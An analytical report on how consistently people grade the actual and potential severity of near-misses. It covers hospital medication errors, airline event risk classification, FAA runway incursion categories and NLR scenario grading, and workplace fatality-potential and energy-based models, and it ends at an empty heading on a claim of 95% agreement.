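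Some nurses seem to have graded by a category's name instead of its definition. For the mislabelled specimen, 103 nurses chose "sentinel event", the category for deaths. Only 47 said that the harm was permanent, so at least 56 of the 103 did not think it would last, or were unsure. They may have been using "sentinel event" loosely, to mean an event that calls for a serious response. 64 nurses also classed the medication given at the wrong time as a near-miss, although the two near-miss categories were for errors that had not reached the patient. Clearer names might reduce this disagreement for both actual and potential harm.

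### Inferring actual harm

Grading actual harm also takes some imagination. Suppose a patient with pneumonia gets an antibiotic a day late and leaves hospital after ten days. To grade the harm, someone has to estimate how long the patient would have stayed if the antibiotic had been on time. Grading potential harm instead requires imagining what would have happened if an error had reached the patient.

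The Australian children's hospital that compared potential with actual harm used 28 expert panels to judge actual harm. According to *Developing a process to measure actual harm from medication error*, the panels reviewed 566 cases rated in the top three categories for potential severity and found evidence of actual harm in 89. They were very confident in only about 65% of the cases where they found none, and could not firmly rule out harm in the rest, even with the patients' records.

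Doctors can disagree about whether any harm occurred. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners (GPs) judged whether prisoners' records showed avoidable harm. They agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12, because in most cases nobody found harm. If the reviewers found harm equally often, these figures imply that each found it in about 4% of cases, and that when one did, the other agreed only about one time in six. The GPs and the research team agreed on 69% of a set of 335 cases. The GPs often proposed harm where the researchers saw poor care that had harmed nobody.

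Agreement on actual harm can be much better than this. *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* reports good reliability for a scale that grades medical complications in newborns. Observers agreed more when the scale had criteria specific to the complication than when they had to use its general criteria.

### The English severity scale

Two British studies used the five-point scale of the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), which collected incident reports from hospitals in England and Wales. Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, recruited 40 staff at a 900-bed teaching hospital in north-west England, with equal numbers of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The staff graded nine medication errors twice.

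Mean severity scores were 25 for technicians, 23.6 for nurses and 19.4 for both pharmacists and doctors. If these are totals over the nine errors, nurses graded the average error about half a level higher than doctors did. Bourne and colleagues found almost the same gap between nurses and doctors for prescribing errors in critical care. Williams and Ashcroft also found wide variation within each profession, and marked differences between the grades the same person gave on the two occasions. Some of the disagreement between raters therefore reflects individual raters' inconsistency rather than settled differences of opinion.

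In *Professionals' Perceptions of Harm Arising from Medication Safety Incidents*, a University of Nottingham dissertation, Thompson (2022) gave five scenarios to 25 pharmacists, 23 pharmacy technicians, 18 nurses and midwives, 12 allied health professionals and 11 doctors. The scenarios described medication errors at different stages, from prescribing to giving the drug. Respondents graded both the harm that had resulted and the harm that could have resulted if nobody had identified the error. They had no guidance on how to use the scale.

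Among raters in the same profession, grades varied more for actual harm than for potential harm. Thompson suggests that potential harm may be easier to assess because people view it through a "worst-case-scenario lens".

Raters may agree more easily on the worst possible outcome than on actual harm. When respondents explained how they had graded actual harm, they mentioned symptoms and distress, extra monitoring, extra treatment, length of stay, long-term effects and whether the harm was reversible. Two people who know exactly what happened to a patient can still weigh these differently. Someone who considers only the worst outcome has less to weigh, because if an error could have killed the patient, a few extra days in hospital hardly affect the grade. The pharmacist and the ward manager would probably agree about the insulin order if they both graded the worst conceivable outcome.

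The differences between professions were mostly small. Doctors gave the highest total scores for both kinds of harm, and technicians gave the lowest for potential harm, roughly the reverse of what Williams and Ashcroft had found. The differences in total scores were not statistically significant for either kind of harm. In one scenario, about an error in giving a drug, technicians' grades for potential harm differed significantly from those of every other group except the allied health professionals (p = 0.028 for the overall comparison). If there were ten comparisons, one for each kind of harm in each scenario, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. A hospital would have little basis for adjusting its staff's grades according to their profession.

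Nor did people with training in assessing medication risks give significantly different scores from those without it, though their grades may have varied less.

### Bunching at the top of the scale

The variation may be low simply because raters who consider the worst conceivable outcome give nearly every error a grade near the top.

Invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose many raters grade five errors on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (death). The actual harm was level 2 for two errors, level 3 for one and level 4 for two. Each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the right level, a 20% chance of going one too high and a 20% chance of going one too low. When they grade the worst harm each error could have caused, each rater has an 80% chance of choosing 5 and a 20% chance of choosing 4, regardless of the error.

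| | Actual harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the grades for one error | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Chance that two raters match | 44% | 68% |
| Variance between errors | 0.8 | 0 |
| Error variance | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.67 | 0 |

Worst-case grades look easier to give because they vary less and match more often, but they don't show which error was worse. Thompson's result can be explained equally well by this lack of variation or by a worst-case view making the task easier. The two explanations overlap, because considering only the worst outcome simplifies grading partly by removing differences between cases.

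The scenario in which technicians differed from other groups is weak evidence against extreme bunching. If everyone had graded its potential harm as death, the groups would not have differed. A better test would include a few trivial errors, such as a vitamin tablet given an hour late, to see whether raters grade their potential harm as low.

Raters do not always put potential harm near the top. Stephens, Wu and Pawluk, in a poster on their COMPARE trial, took 108 medication incidents from a children's hospital in British Columbia, leaving out near-misses. Three pharmacists, one of them still a resident, graded the potential harm of each from 0 to 4. For four incidents, all three gave different grades. The other 104 compare as follows with the actual harm recorded in the incident reports:

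| | No harm | Minor harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 98 | 6 | 0 |
| Potential harm | 19 | 73 | 12 |

Here the grades for actual harm clustered at the bottom of the scale. Two people grading the actual harm of these incidents would have agreed nearly every time, simply because so few patients were hurt. Whether grades vary less for actual or potential harm therefore depends heavily on the cases. Thompson used five scenarios, and five others might have given the opposite result.

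The pharmacists' kappa for potential harm was 0.29 on the full scale. The two practising pharmacists, one a specialist in medication safety and the other in the care of children, agreed least (0.20), while the resident and the medication safety specialist agreed most (0.48). The incident reports listed 21 incidents as ones that could have caused severe harm or death, and the pharmacists graded only 8 of those as potentially severe. The reports listed the potential of another 42 incidents as unknown.

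When Stephens and colleagues merged the five levels into severe and not severe, kappa rose to 0.52. The Korean nurses' grades, which mostly concern actual harm, can be merged in the same way by counting severe harm and sentinel events as serious. Their kappa then rises from 0.21 to 0.50. The two merged figures are similar, so they give no sign that potential harm is much harder to grade than actual harm, but the cases differ too much for the similarity to mean a great deal.

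Worst-case grades can also distinguish between cases if raters use a consistent rule. Hansson, Olsrud and colleagues (2019), in *Swedish national survey on MR safety compared with CT*, collected reports of incidents from staff who work with magnetic resonance (MR) scanners, whose magnets can pull loose metal objects across a room. Four specialists graded every incident from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic) by the worst outcome a similar incident could have. Only 16% of the MR incidents received a 4.

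Of those incidents, 79 involved flying objects, and the potential grade depended on the type of object. Keys, phones and other small blunt items got a 2, scissors and wheelchairs got a 3, and oxygen tanks and beds got a 4. Another hospital could probably reproduce these grades from the list of objects alone. The specialists seem to have graded a worst credible outcome for each type of object. They can't have graded the worst conceivable one, because a flying key could permanently blind someone in one eye, which is worse than the temporary disability that a 2 covers. They agreed on every grade through discussion, so there is no figure for how often their independent grades would have matched.

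### Both kinds of harm judged by the same people

The fairest comparison has the same people judge both kinds of harm. Besides Thompson's dissertation, the closest example is *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*. Kunac and colleagues' reviewers agreed much better on whether a drug had harmed a child than on whether an event could have harmed one. The confidence interval for potential events is wide, but its upper limit, a kappa of 0.40, is well below the lower limit of 0.69 for actual harm. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although part of it could come from how common each kind of event was.

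In *Development and Interrater Agreement of a Novel Classification System* (2023), Stone, Jiang and colleagues had two senior and two junior surgeons at an American ear, nose and throat department classify 174 near-misses and harmful events under three schemes. Kappa was 0.33 for the NCC MERP index, 0.42 for a new scheme designed to include near-misses, and 0.47 for Clavien-Dindo, which grades surgical complications by the treatment they require. The surgeons agreed strongly about complications, which suggests they found near-misses harder to classify, but each kappa combines both kinds of event.

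The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why Kunac and colleagues' results seem to contradict Thompson's. The reviewers in the children's study had to decide whether an event could have caused harm at all, and so how far to follow a chain of unlikely steps. Thompson's respondents were given an error, told to assume that nobody had identified it, and asked only to grade how bad the result could have been. Differences in what raters imagine may cause more disagreement about whether harm was possible than about how severe it could have been. If so, a hospital that measures agreement only on the near-misses its staff have chosen to grade will miss much of the disagreement, which arises earlier, when someone decides whether a report describes a near-miss or a harmless slip.

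## Airline events and runway incursions

The hospital studies do not show whether raters would agree more if they knew exactly which outcome to grade. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to assess 12 real events. For each event, the investigators answered separate questions about the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk. Their agreement was low to moderate.

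The VA's phrase "most likely 'worst case'" lets one rater grade a likely outcome while another grades a terrible one. The airline's investigators answered a separate question about each, and their agreement was still only moderate at best. Clearer wording can therefore remove only part of the disagreement. With 12 events, though, any measure of agreement is imprecise, and it would have been lower if the events were similar in severity.

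Investigators can still disagree about what accident a near-miss could have become. For example, an airliner lands with weak brakes after a maintenance error and stops just short of the end of the runway with a few burst tyres. One investigator thinks the most credible accident is a slow roll onto the grass with a few injuries. Another remembers that the airline also flies to an airport with a steep drop beyond the runway, and pictures a wreck with many deaths. Even the worst outcome depends on whether they imagine the same aircraft, half empty that day, or a larger, full one.

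Karanikas and Kaspers also used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and only 4 proved reliable enough to use as experts. Such software usually relies on test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true figure nine times in ten. The software gives the most weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true figure about that often. An expert whose ranges miss on five questions out of ten is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about one time in 600.

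If the airline's test worked this way, the ten other pilots may know a lot about flying but misjudge how much they know. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers urge organisations to distinguish experience from expertise and to train staff in published methods of expert judgement. They do not fault the skills of experienced staff.

Near-misses have no gold standard, because nobody can check what the airliner with the burst tyres would have done on a wet day. Test questions with known answers can partly make up for this. For example, an airline can look up how often its aircraft stop in the last tenth of a runway and see which investigators estimate that well. It is harder to establish whether those investigators are also good at imagining accidents.

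### Event risk classification

The Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) Working Group (2008), made up of safety practitioners from airlines and other organisations, had already found fault with older methods of grading events. It called potential outcomes "very subjective" and said the effectiveness of barriers (safeguards) was difficult to estimate. For grading single events, it proposed a method called event risk classification.

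The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, describes the method in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). The rater answers two questions:

- If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
- How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

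Each question has four possible answers, giving a grid of 16 boxes. The four boxes in the bottom row share one value, so the grid has 13 different positions. The values run from 1 for a benign event to 2,500 and fall into green, yellow and red bands. An airline can use the result to decide whether to investigate, and can add up the values of all its events to see whether risk is rising.

Because the values grow exponentially, those totals are sensitive to disagreement. A single event at the top of the grid counts as much as 2,500 benign ones. If two raters disagree about that event, the difference between their monthly totals could exceed the value of everything else the airline's staff reported.

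The first question asks for the most credible outcome because a worst-case question would produce little variation. Stuart Grimsey, a consultant at the aviation safety firm Baines Simmons, argues that if raters used the worst credible outcome, they would put every event in the top row. Nearly any serious fault in an airliner could, with enough bad luck, kill everyone on board. The same bunching could explain why hospital staff varied less when they graded potential harm. Grimsey's argument is plausible, but he bases it on experience with the method rather than a comparison of grades.

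Asking separate questions also lets raters see where they differ, as Mayo Clinic Arizona's three-digit score does. Two investigators might agree that the most credible accident for the airliner with weak brakes was rolling off the end of the runway, with some injuries. One might judge that only luck prevented this, while the other credits the crew for braking early.

ICAO considers the method far less subjective than a typical risk matrix, on which raters grade both the severity of an outcome and its likelihood, because the event has already happened and raters don't have to guess how likely it was. They do have to judge the barriers, however, which the working group itself had listed as difficult, and ICAO accepts that some subjectivity remains there. It relies on subject experts to reduce that subjectivity, and the airline pilots' results are a reason to test those experts first.

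ICAO cites no study in which several people scored the same events independently, so its claim of greater consistency rests on the design of the process. It also acknowledges that nobody has reviewed the process since 2010 and that the working group no longer meets. An airline could test consistency itself by having two colleagues separately score the same hundred reports.

### The vote on runway incursions

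A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. Most are harmless, but 583 people died in the collision at Tenerife in 1977. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded about a thousand incursions a year from 2008 to 2013, according to *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation* (2016), by researchers at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the FAA.

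ICAO recommends five severity categories. ICAO's *Runway Incursion Assessment Team Meeting Guidance* gives default rules for the US team that assigns these categories. The table pairs the categories with the default rules.

| Category | Definition | US default |
|---|---|---|
| A | The parties narrowly avoided a collision | Both on or above the runway, within 100 feet of each other horizontally or vertically |
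| B | Separation decreased, with significant potential for a collision | None |
| C | Ample time or distance to avoid a collision | Intruder crossed the holding line but stopped over 100 feet from the runway edge; or both within the runway edges and at least 2,000 feet apart (200 feet vertically in an overflight) |
| D | An incursion with no immediate safety consequences | Only one aircraft, vehicle or pedestrian involved |
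| E | Too little evidence, or conflicting evidence | Too little data |

Three parts of the aviation system (air traffic, flight standards and airports) each cast one vote in the assessment. Members of the same organisation must agree before it votes, while consensus between organisations is "highly desirable but not required". The team can postpone a decision until it has more data. If a reported separation is under 4,000 feet and a ground radar recording exists, the team must obtain it before deciding.

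Besides distance, the team considers the geometry of the encounter, any evasive action, the time available to react, the weather and runway surface, and failures such as a blocked radio channel. For example, abandoning a take-off after rolling 300 feet adds more to the severity than stopping within 30 feet. NLR points out that there are no strict rules for combining these factors, so the category depends on the particular team's judgement.

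None of the defaults leads to a B, so every B comes from the team's own assessment. This leaves the most room for judgement on a grade that matters a great deal. In one case that the FAA graded B, a Dash 8 turboprop went past its holding point, and a landing jet climbed away and passed 200 feet above it. The turboprop was then 104 feet from the centre of a 150-foot-wide runway, or 29 feet outside its edge. That was too close to the runway for one of the C defaults, not far enough onto it for the other, and too far below the jet for an A.

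Three votes could provide evidence of reliability if each organisation voted before hearing from the others and the FAA published the votes. Since the guidance encourages consensus, a final category of B may equally well reflect immediate agreement or a long argument between raters who favoured A and C.

Percent agreement would not show how consistently teams rate severity either, because so few incursions are rated serious. From 2008 to 2013, only 0.6% were category A and another 0.6% category B, with 40% in C and 59% in D. Two teams that each picked 1.2% of incursions at random and called them serious (A or B) would agree on whether an incursion was serious 97.6% of the time. The small numbers also make trends sensitive to a few ratings. The FAA recorded 39 category A incursions in those six years, or six or seven a year, so a team that moved two of them to B in one year would lower that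 year's count by nearly a third.

### A calculator modelled on expert raters

The FAA and the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research centre, developed a computer program to make the categories more consistent between teams and countries. According to *Validation of New Technology Using Legacy Metrics* (Joslin, 2014), an analyst enters the closest horizontal or vertical distance and adjusts for factors such as visibility, aircraft size, braking conditions, evasive manoeuvres and human error. The program returns an A, B or C. Category D is for incursions without a conflict.

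The designers first set the severity for each type of encounter at various distances, once with all the other factors at their most favourable and once with them at their least favourable. The program calculates a rating for each new incursion from these set severities, so two analysts who enter the same values always get the same category.

Raters using the calculator may still enter different values. Joslin notes that the distances sometimes come from observers' subjective impressions of how close two aircraft came. Under the US defaults, an estimate of 90 feet can lead to an automatic A, while an estimate of 110 feet can leave the rating open to discussion. The calculator shifts disagreement from the final grade to the inputs, where better radar recordings can reduce it. Recordings could not reduce disagreement in the same way among hospital raters, who have to imagine how much harm an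 overdose would have caused.

ICAO said the calculator was meant to apply the same decision processes as the FAA's expert raters. Its designers called comparisons with existing FAA ratings encouraging, and left the program's settings open to adjustment until they had validated it. The FAA in turn uses the calculator to check the categories assigned to new incursions. Even a close match between the calculator and the raters would show only that the program imitates them, as the radiotherapy models imitated the Seattle panel. The program would also reproduce any habit the raters share, such as giving too little weight to closing speed.

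Joslin's own experiment used a different set of rules, those of SURF-IA, a cockpit system that alerts pilots when it predicts a conflict on the runway. For example, if an aircraft is approaching an occupied runway, the system issues a caution 35 seconds before the aircraft would reach the runway and a warning at 15 seconds. Two expert raters watched video reconstructions of nine incursions caused by pilots, all in category A or B, and judged whether the system would have sounded an alert.

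The raters agreed on all nine cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were so few cases and the raters were applying written criteria to precise surveillance data, without having to imagine an accident. They still complained that some definitions were unclear, especially that of being "on the runway". The FAA counts an aircraft as on the runway once any part of it passes the holding line, while the warning system generally doesn't count it until it reaches the runway's shoulder.

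For three of the nine serious incursions, the raters agreed that the warning system would not have issued an alert. It was not designed to respond to helicopters, to a single aircraft taking off from the wrong runway, or to an aircraft that enters a runway when another has already left the ground and is about to pass overhead. The FAA's categories and the warning system both use explicit rules, but their results differ in these cases because the categories measure how close the aircraft came, while the system predicts whether they are about to meet. Applying either set of rules consistently does not show that it is the better measure of danger.

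### What closest distance leaves out

The NLR team mainly objects that the categories reflect how an incursion happened to end. To see how strongly distance determines the category, the team extracted the closest distances from the written accounts of incursions. Most A and B incursions had a closest horizontal distance of under 40 metres. Most C incursions fell between about 300 and 2,500 metres, and D incursions that involved a landing aircraft were always above 1,280 metres. This pattern is expected, since distance comes first among the factors that rating teams consider, but it confirms that the other factors seldom override distance.

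Four of the team's examples involve a pilot who entered a runway without permission. In three of them, another aircraft was about to land and had to fly over the one on the runway or break off its landing and climb away.

| What the pilot did | How it ended | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Lined up, apparently believing this was allowed | Landing aircraft flew over at about 15 metres | A |
| Lined up, apparently believing this was allowed | Landing aircraft went around at about 400 metres | C |
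| Entered the runway while lost after a wrong turn | Landing aircraft went around at about 1,600 metres | D |
| Lined up and took off without clearance | No other aircraft in conflict | D |

The NLR team calls these the same type of error and attributes the different grades to whether a landing aircraft happened to be nearby. It suggests the unauthorised take-off may have been the riskiest of the four, because the pilot created two chances of conflict, first by lining up and then by taking off.

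The first two cases support the objection best. The lost pilot is a less convincing match. The team argues elsewhere that pilots who don't know they are on a runway are more dangerous than those who do, because they are less likely to look out for traffic. The difference between 15 and 400 metres is also not entirely luck. In the second case the landing aircraft was told to go around, so a safeguard worked, and a grade that reflects this gives some information about how well the airport is protected.

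A rough calculation shows how much a rating can depend on timing. The US guidance does not count an aircraft as involved if it is a mile or more from the start of the runway, and an airliner covers that last mile in about 25 seconds. Suppose a pilot strays onto a runway where an airliner lands every two minutes, and the controller notices at once. An airliner will be within the last mile about one time in five. Otherwise, the incursion involves only one aircraft and gets a D by default. At an airport with a landing every 20 minutes, the same mistake would get a D about 98% of the time. The risk really is higher at the busier airport, but it is chance whether a given pilot there strays while an airliner is in the last mile.

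Runway incursions suit grading by proximity better than intercepted drug errors do, because the feared outcome is nearly always a collision and the cases differ less in how bad it would be. If hospitals graded drug errors by how near the syringe came to the patient, graders would seldom disagree, but a tenfold overdose of insulin stopped by the pharmacy would rank as less serious than a surplus vitamin injection stopped by a nurse at the bedside. The distance rules for runway incursions produce consistent grades because they are based on how close two aircraft came, whereas raters of potential severity have to say what could have happened.

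In practice, safety managers risk focusing their investigations on the wrong incursions. The NLR team worries that airports learn too little from the 98.8% of incursions in categories C and D and overreact to the few in A and B. If most serious incursions are ordinary errors with bad timing, investigators could learn the same lessons from the harmless ones, which are far more common.

### Grading by scenario

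The NLR team proposes to grade each incursion by the situation when it began and to ignore how it ended. An analyst describes that situation with a fixed list of features, such as what each aircraft was doing, who made the mistake, what the pilots intended and the visibility. The list produces 169 main scenarios. Each has up to 243 variants, which combine three sizes of each aircraft, three positions along the runway, three distances for the holding line and three levels of visibility.

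Werfelman (2016), in *Re-Evaluating*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, summarises the steps that follow. The analyst estimates how often each scenario occurs per take-off or landing. Computer simulations supply the chance that it leads to a collision, and further modelling supplies the likely injuries and damage. The risk of a given level of harm is the product of the three:

risk = P(scenario) × P(collision, given the scenario) × P(harm, given the collision)

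Suppose a country has 50 million take-offs and landings in a year and 1,000 incursions. Of these, 100 fit one particular scenario, and another 40 fit it and one alternative equally well. The NLR team divides such ambiguous cases evenly, so it counts 120 incursions for the scenario, or 2.4 per million movements. If the simulations produce a collision one time in 1,000, the country can expect 0.12 collisions a year from this scenario, or about one every eight years. This method assigns the same collision risk to every incursion that fits the scenario, whether the other aircraft passed 15 metres away or was far away.

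Raters now choose a scenario instead of imagining an accident. The NLR team tried this on 232 incursions from categories A, B and C and matched all but three to a scenario. The exceptions involved a balloon, a conflict between two helicopters and a low approach. About two-thirds of the incursions fitted exactly one main scenario, and nearly a third fitted between two and four. These figures don't show whether a second analyst would have made the same choices. The team had also used US incursions from these categories to develop the list of scenarios, so a high rate of fit is less surprising than it would be for incursions from another country.

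Ambiguity mostly arose because the reports omitted what the pilot was thinking. Controllers' reasoning was usually clear from the accounts, but a pilot who crossed a runway might have misunderstood an instruction or mistaken the runway for a taxiway. Dividing such cases evenly between the two explanations can distort the result. If lost pilots collided in 1% of incursions and pilots who knew they were crossing in 0.1%, an even split would give an average of 0.55%. If only a fifth of the pilots were lost, the true average would be 0.28%, about half that.

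Such gaps were most common in reports of minor incursions, where the scheme is supposed to be most useful. In category C, 43% of incursions fitted more than one main scenario, compared with 25% in category A, because staff write fuller accounts of serious events. To learn from minor incursions, an aviation authority would have to interview pilots about events that it now files with a short description.

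Single-aircraft incursions are even harder to match to a scenario, because the list describes conflicts between two parties. In 2010, 492 of the FAA's 574 category D incursions involved only one aircraft, vehicle or person. Those 492 were about half of all incursions that year. To classify the case of the pilot who took off without clearance from an empty runway, an analyst would first have to decide what other aircraft to imagine there, and two analysts might imagine different ones.

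The simulations take the most work. An authority needs a collision probability for every variant of every scenario it wants to grade, and the 169 main scenarios could have as many as 41,000 variants. The models also contain assumptions about how quickly pilots look up and controllers react. An error in one of these assumptions would make the grades wrong for every incursion in the scenario, even though they would be perfectly repeatable.

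Collisions are too rare to be much use for checking the models, since the FAA's category A records for 2008 to 2013 included only one, between an aircraft and a vehicle. But Werfelman reports that the researchers would keep information about how incursions end and use it to validate the models. If a simulation gives a 5% chance that a certain kind of incursion ends with two aircraft within 40 metres of each other, an authority with records of a few hundred such incursions can test that figure by counting how many ended that way.

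## Workplace safety: risk matrices and tests for fatal potential

When a tool falls off a scaffold and hits nobody, a safety officer has to grade the event. Few industrial firms could simulate every way the tool might have fallen, so they use simpler methods. Some use a matrix of severity and likelihood, as the VA does. Others ask only whether the event could have killed or seriously injured someone.

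### Risk matrices

Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, tested how consistently analysts use risk matrices to assess workplace hazards, rather than near-miss reports. They had 44 analysts, mostly ergonomists and engineers, assess six hazards at a factory that makes airbags. The hazards included noise, objects that could fall on someone's feet and a fork-lift truck that could hit a worker. All the analysts had the same descriptions, pictures, videos and measurements. Each rated every hazard with four methods, and 39 did so again five months later.

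Two of the methods combine only severity and likelihood. The other two add factors such as how many people are exposed and what safety procedures are in place. All four convert the ratings into one of five risk levels, which set how urgently the firm should act.

Krippendorff's alpha between analysts ranged from 0 to 0.3 for the risk level and from about 0.25 to 0.5 for severity alone. The Seattle radiotherapy staff's 0.376 falls within the range for severity. Carvalho and Melo also compared each analyst's risk levels with the same analyst's levels five months later, and alpha was between 0.2 and 0.6. The analysts were often inconsistent with themselves, as were the hospital staff in Williams and Ashcroft's study.

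Risk levels are probably less reliable than severity ratings because analysts can disagree about every factor that goes into them. Suppose two analysts have a 70% chance of giving the same rating on each factor, independently of the others. They would match on both factors of a simple matrix 49% of the time. A longer method, named after William T. Fine, combines consequence, exposure and probability, and they would match on all three 34% of the time. Different ratings can still lead to the same risk level, so the final levels would match somewhat more often than these figures.

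For three of the six hazards, agreement on severity was above 80% with the two simple methods. Carvalho and Melo attribute this to clear descriptions of the levels. But both methods have only three levels of severity, and analysts agree by chance more often when there are fewer levels.

The four methods also produced significantly different risk levels for the same hazards. A firm that switches matrices could therefore change which hazards it deals with first, even if its analysts' judgments stay the same.

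These results apply only partly to near-misses. An analyst who assesses a hazard must predict how often it will cause an accident, whereas someone who grades a near-miss starts from an event that has already happened. The severity figures are more relevant, because both tasks require the rater to decide which accident to picture. For example, a fork-lift truck could bruise a worker's foot or crush his chest. However, any alpha based on only six hazards is imprecise.

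### Asking whether an event could have killed

Many firms want to find the few minor events that deserve a full investigation, and a yes-or-no question seems enough for that. *Safety Classification and Learning (SCL) Model* (Hallowell, 2023) explains that American electric companies became interested in finding such events because their rate of serious injuries and deaths had levelled off, even though their rate of recorded injuries had fallen steadily for a decade. No single company had enough deaths to learn from, so companies began to look for potential serious injuries and fatalities (PSIFs), events that could have killed or gravely injured someone but did not.

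If raters rely on open judgement to decide whether a near-miss could have killed someone, an imaginative rater can always say yes. For example, a person who trips on a level floor could die by hitting their head in just the wrong way. Hallowell and 20 safety leaders from the industry concluded that raters should ask whether a serious injury or death was the most likely outcome. This changes the test from the worst conceivable outcome to the most credible one, in the terms used for the insulin order.

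Other firms use decision trees. A rater answers a list of questions, such as whether the event involved a confined space, a suspended load or a fall of more than 48 inches, and rates the event as potentially fatal if any answer is yes. In the Safety+Health column *Using artificial intelligence to identify serious injury and fatality potential*, consultants at DEKRA say that decision trees work but that many organisations struggle to implement and sustain them. DEKRA has a commercial interest in the subject, and the column gives no figures on rater agreement to support either claim.

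Hallowell's team found that such lists did little to limit raters' judgement. Some items require the rater to decide whether a voltage or a moving object was sufficient to cause serious harm, which is the question the list was meant to answer. Another covers any exposure that the list does not describe. A rater who thinks an event was dangerous can therefore always find an item to justify a yes, and the list gives no criteria for answering no.

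Small errors also add up over a long list of questions. Suppose a minor event should get a no on all 20 questions, and a rater wrongly answers yes to each one 2% of the time. The rater will rate a third of such events as potentially fatal. Two raters who make these mistakes independently will disagree on 44% of the events.

To test how well existing methods worked, Hallowell's team sent four invented cases to 113 practitioners and asked whether each was a PSIF. Each case involves a worker 70 feet up with an 8-pound tool. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

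| What happens to the tool | Called it a PSIF | Chance that two practitioners agree |
|---|---|---|
| It has no lanyard and stays in the worker's hand, with people working below | 68% | 56% |
| It falls to the ground and injures nobody, with people working below | 93% | 87% |
| It slips but a lanyard catches it, with people working below | 62% | 52% |
| It slips but a lanyard catches it, and a barrier keeps people out of the area below | 35% | 54% |

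On average, two practitioners would agree on 62% of the cases, and kappa for the whole set is just under 0.2. The test was narrow because the four cases were variations on one story, but there was little in them to misread. The practitioners disagreed over whether an event still counted as potentially fatal if it hadn't started or if a safeguard had stopped it.

### The energy of a dropped tool

Some construction and electricity firms calculate how much physical energy a near-miss involved instead of asking raters what could have happened. This method comes from 2017 research by Hallowell and two colleagues, which found that injuries become more severe as the hazard's energy rises. According to *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People*, a study of construction accidents, a serious injury or death becomes the most likely outcome at about 1,500 joules (J).

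For a falling object, the energy is its mass times gravity times the height of the fall. The tool in the survey has a mass of 3.63 kg and falls 21.3 metres:

energy = 3.63 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 21.3 m ≈ 760 J

That is about half of 1,500 J, so the tool is not a high-energy hazard under the construction rule. It would have to fall from about 42 metres to count as one.

The electric companies' model gives the opposite answer, because 8 pounds times 70 feet is 560 foot-pounds, which is above its threshold of 500. The two thresholds are meant to mark the same point, but 500 foot-pounds is only about 680 J. Hallowell's report states that a serious injury or death is the most likely result above 500 foot-pounds, but a chart in the report puts that point at 1,500 J. The chart gives medical treatment or lost working time as the most likely result between 500 and 1,500 J.

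A company may prefer the lower threshold as a precaution. But a builder and an electric company that pool their records could classify the same dropped tool differently, even if both calculate correctly.

Two raters using the same company's rule will calculate the same energy if they know the tool's weight and the height it fell from. If they disagree about either, they can weigh the tool and measure the scaffold. For common hazards, the electric companies' model doesn't require a calculation, since it counts any fall from 4 feet or more and any contact with 50 volts or more as high-energy.

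Raters can't tell from the energy alone whether anybody could have been in the tool's path. One may think of the empty ground where it landed, while another remembers that a colleague walks across that spot every few minutes. The electric companies' model replaces this judgement with a rule that the tool must come within 6 feet (1.8 metres) of a worker, though any distance counts if the worker couldn't get away. Raters can apply this rule consistently if the report records where everyone stood, but a tool that lands 5 feet from someone then counts as more serious than one that lands 7 feet away. The NLR team's objection to grading runway incursions by closest distance applies here too, because a gust of wind could have changed where the tool landed.

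Energy is also of little use for predicting serious injuries from ordinary movements. In one of Hallowell's examples, a woman coming down a staircase rolled her ankle on an extension cord at the last step. She broke the ankle, tore a ligament and was in pain for more than a year. If she had caught the handrail in time, the model would have put the event in its lowest category.

### Safeguards in the electric companies' model

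After answering the model's questions about energy and distance, raters determine whether the event caused a serious injury and whether a direct control was present. A direct control is a safeguard that targets the particular hazard and works even if someone makes a mistake, such as a machine guard or a fall-arrest harness. Training, warning signs and ordinary hard hats don't qualify.

This question settles a case that had divided Hallowell's team. A worker fell from a height of 20 feet and was caught, unhurt, by a harness that worked as designed. Half the team thought the fall was a PSIF, and the other half thought the harness had removed the danger. Under the model, the fall belongs to a category called "capacity", for high-energy releases in which a direct control was present and nobody was seriously hurt. This category is separate from both PSIF and success.

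The rules also classify most of the survey cases. The tool that never fell is an "exposure", because high energy was present without a control but nothing released it. The two tools on lanyards are not PSIFs if the lanyard counts as a direct control. Practitioners agreed most on the remaining case, the tool that hit the ground, but the model can't classify it because the description doesn't say how close the tool came to a worker. It is a PSIF if the tool came within 6 feet and an exposure if not.

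These rules give intercepted errors low priority. In another of Hallowell's examples, a crew was lowering a 7-ton door with workers 4 feet from a badly placed jack, and an observer stopped the job before the jack could tip. The model classes this as an exposure. When a man fell 10 feet with his ladder and bruised his leg, the fall counted as a PSIF, which puts it in a higher tier for investigation. Raters may well agree on both classifications, but a firm that wants to learn from timely catches could reasonably rank the door incident first.

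Raters can also disagree because one of them overlooks a hazard. About a third of the 40 real cases that the team used to develop the model involved more than one source of high energy. The rater must answer the questions separately for each source and keep the most serious result, so someone who misses a live cable while assessing a fall may choose a lower category.

### The claim of 95% agreement

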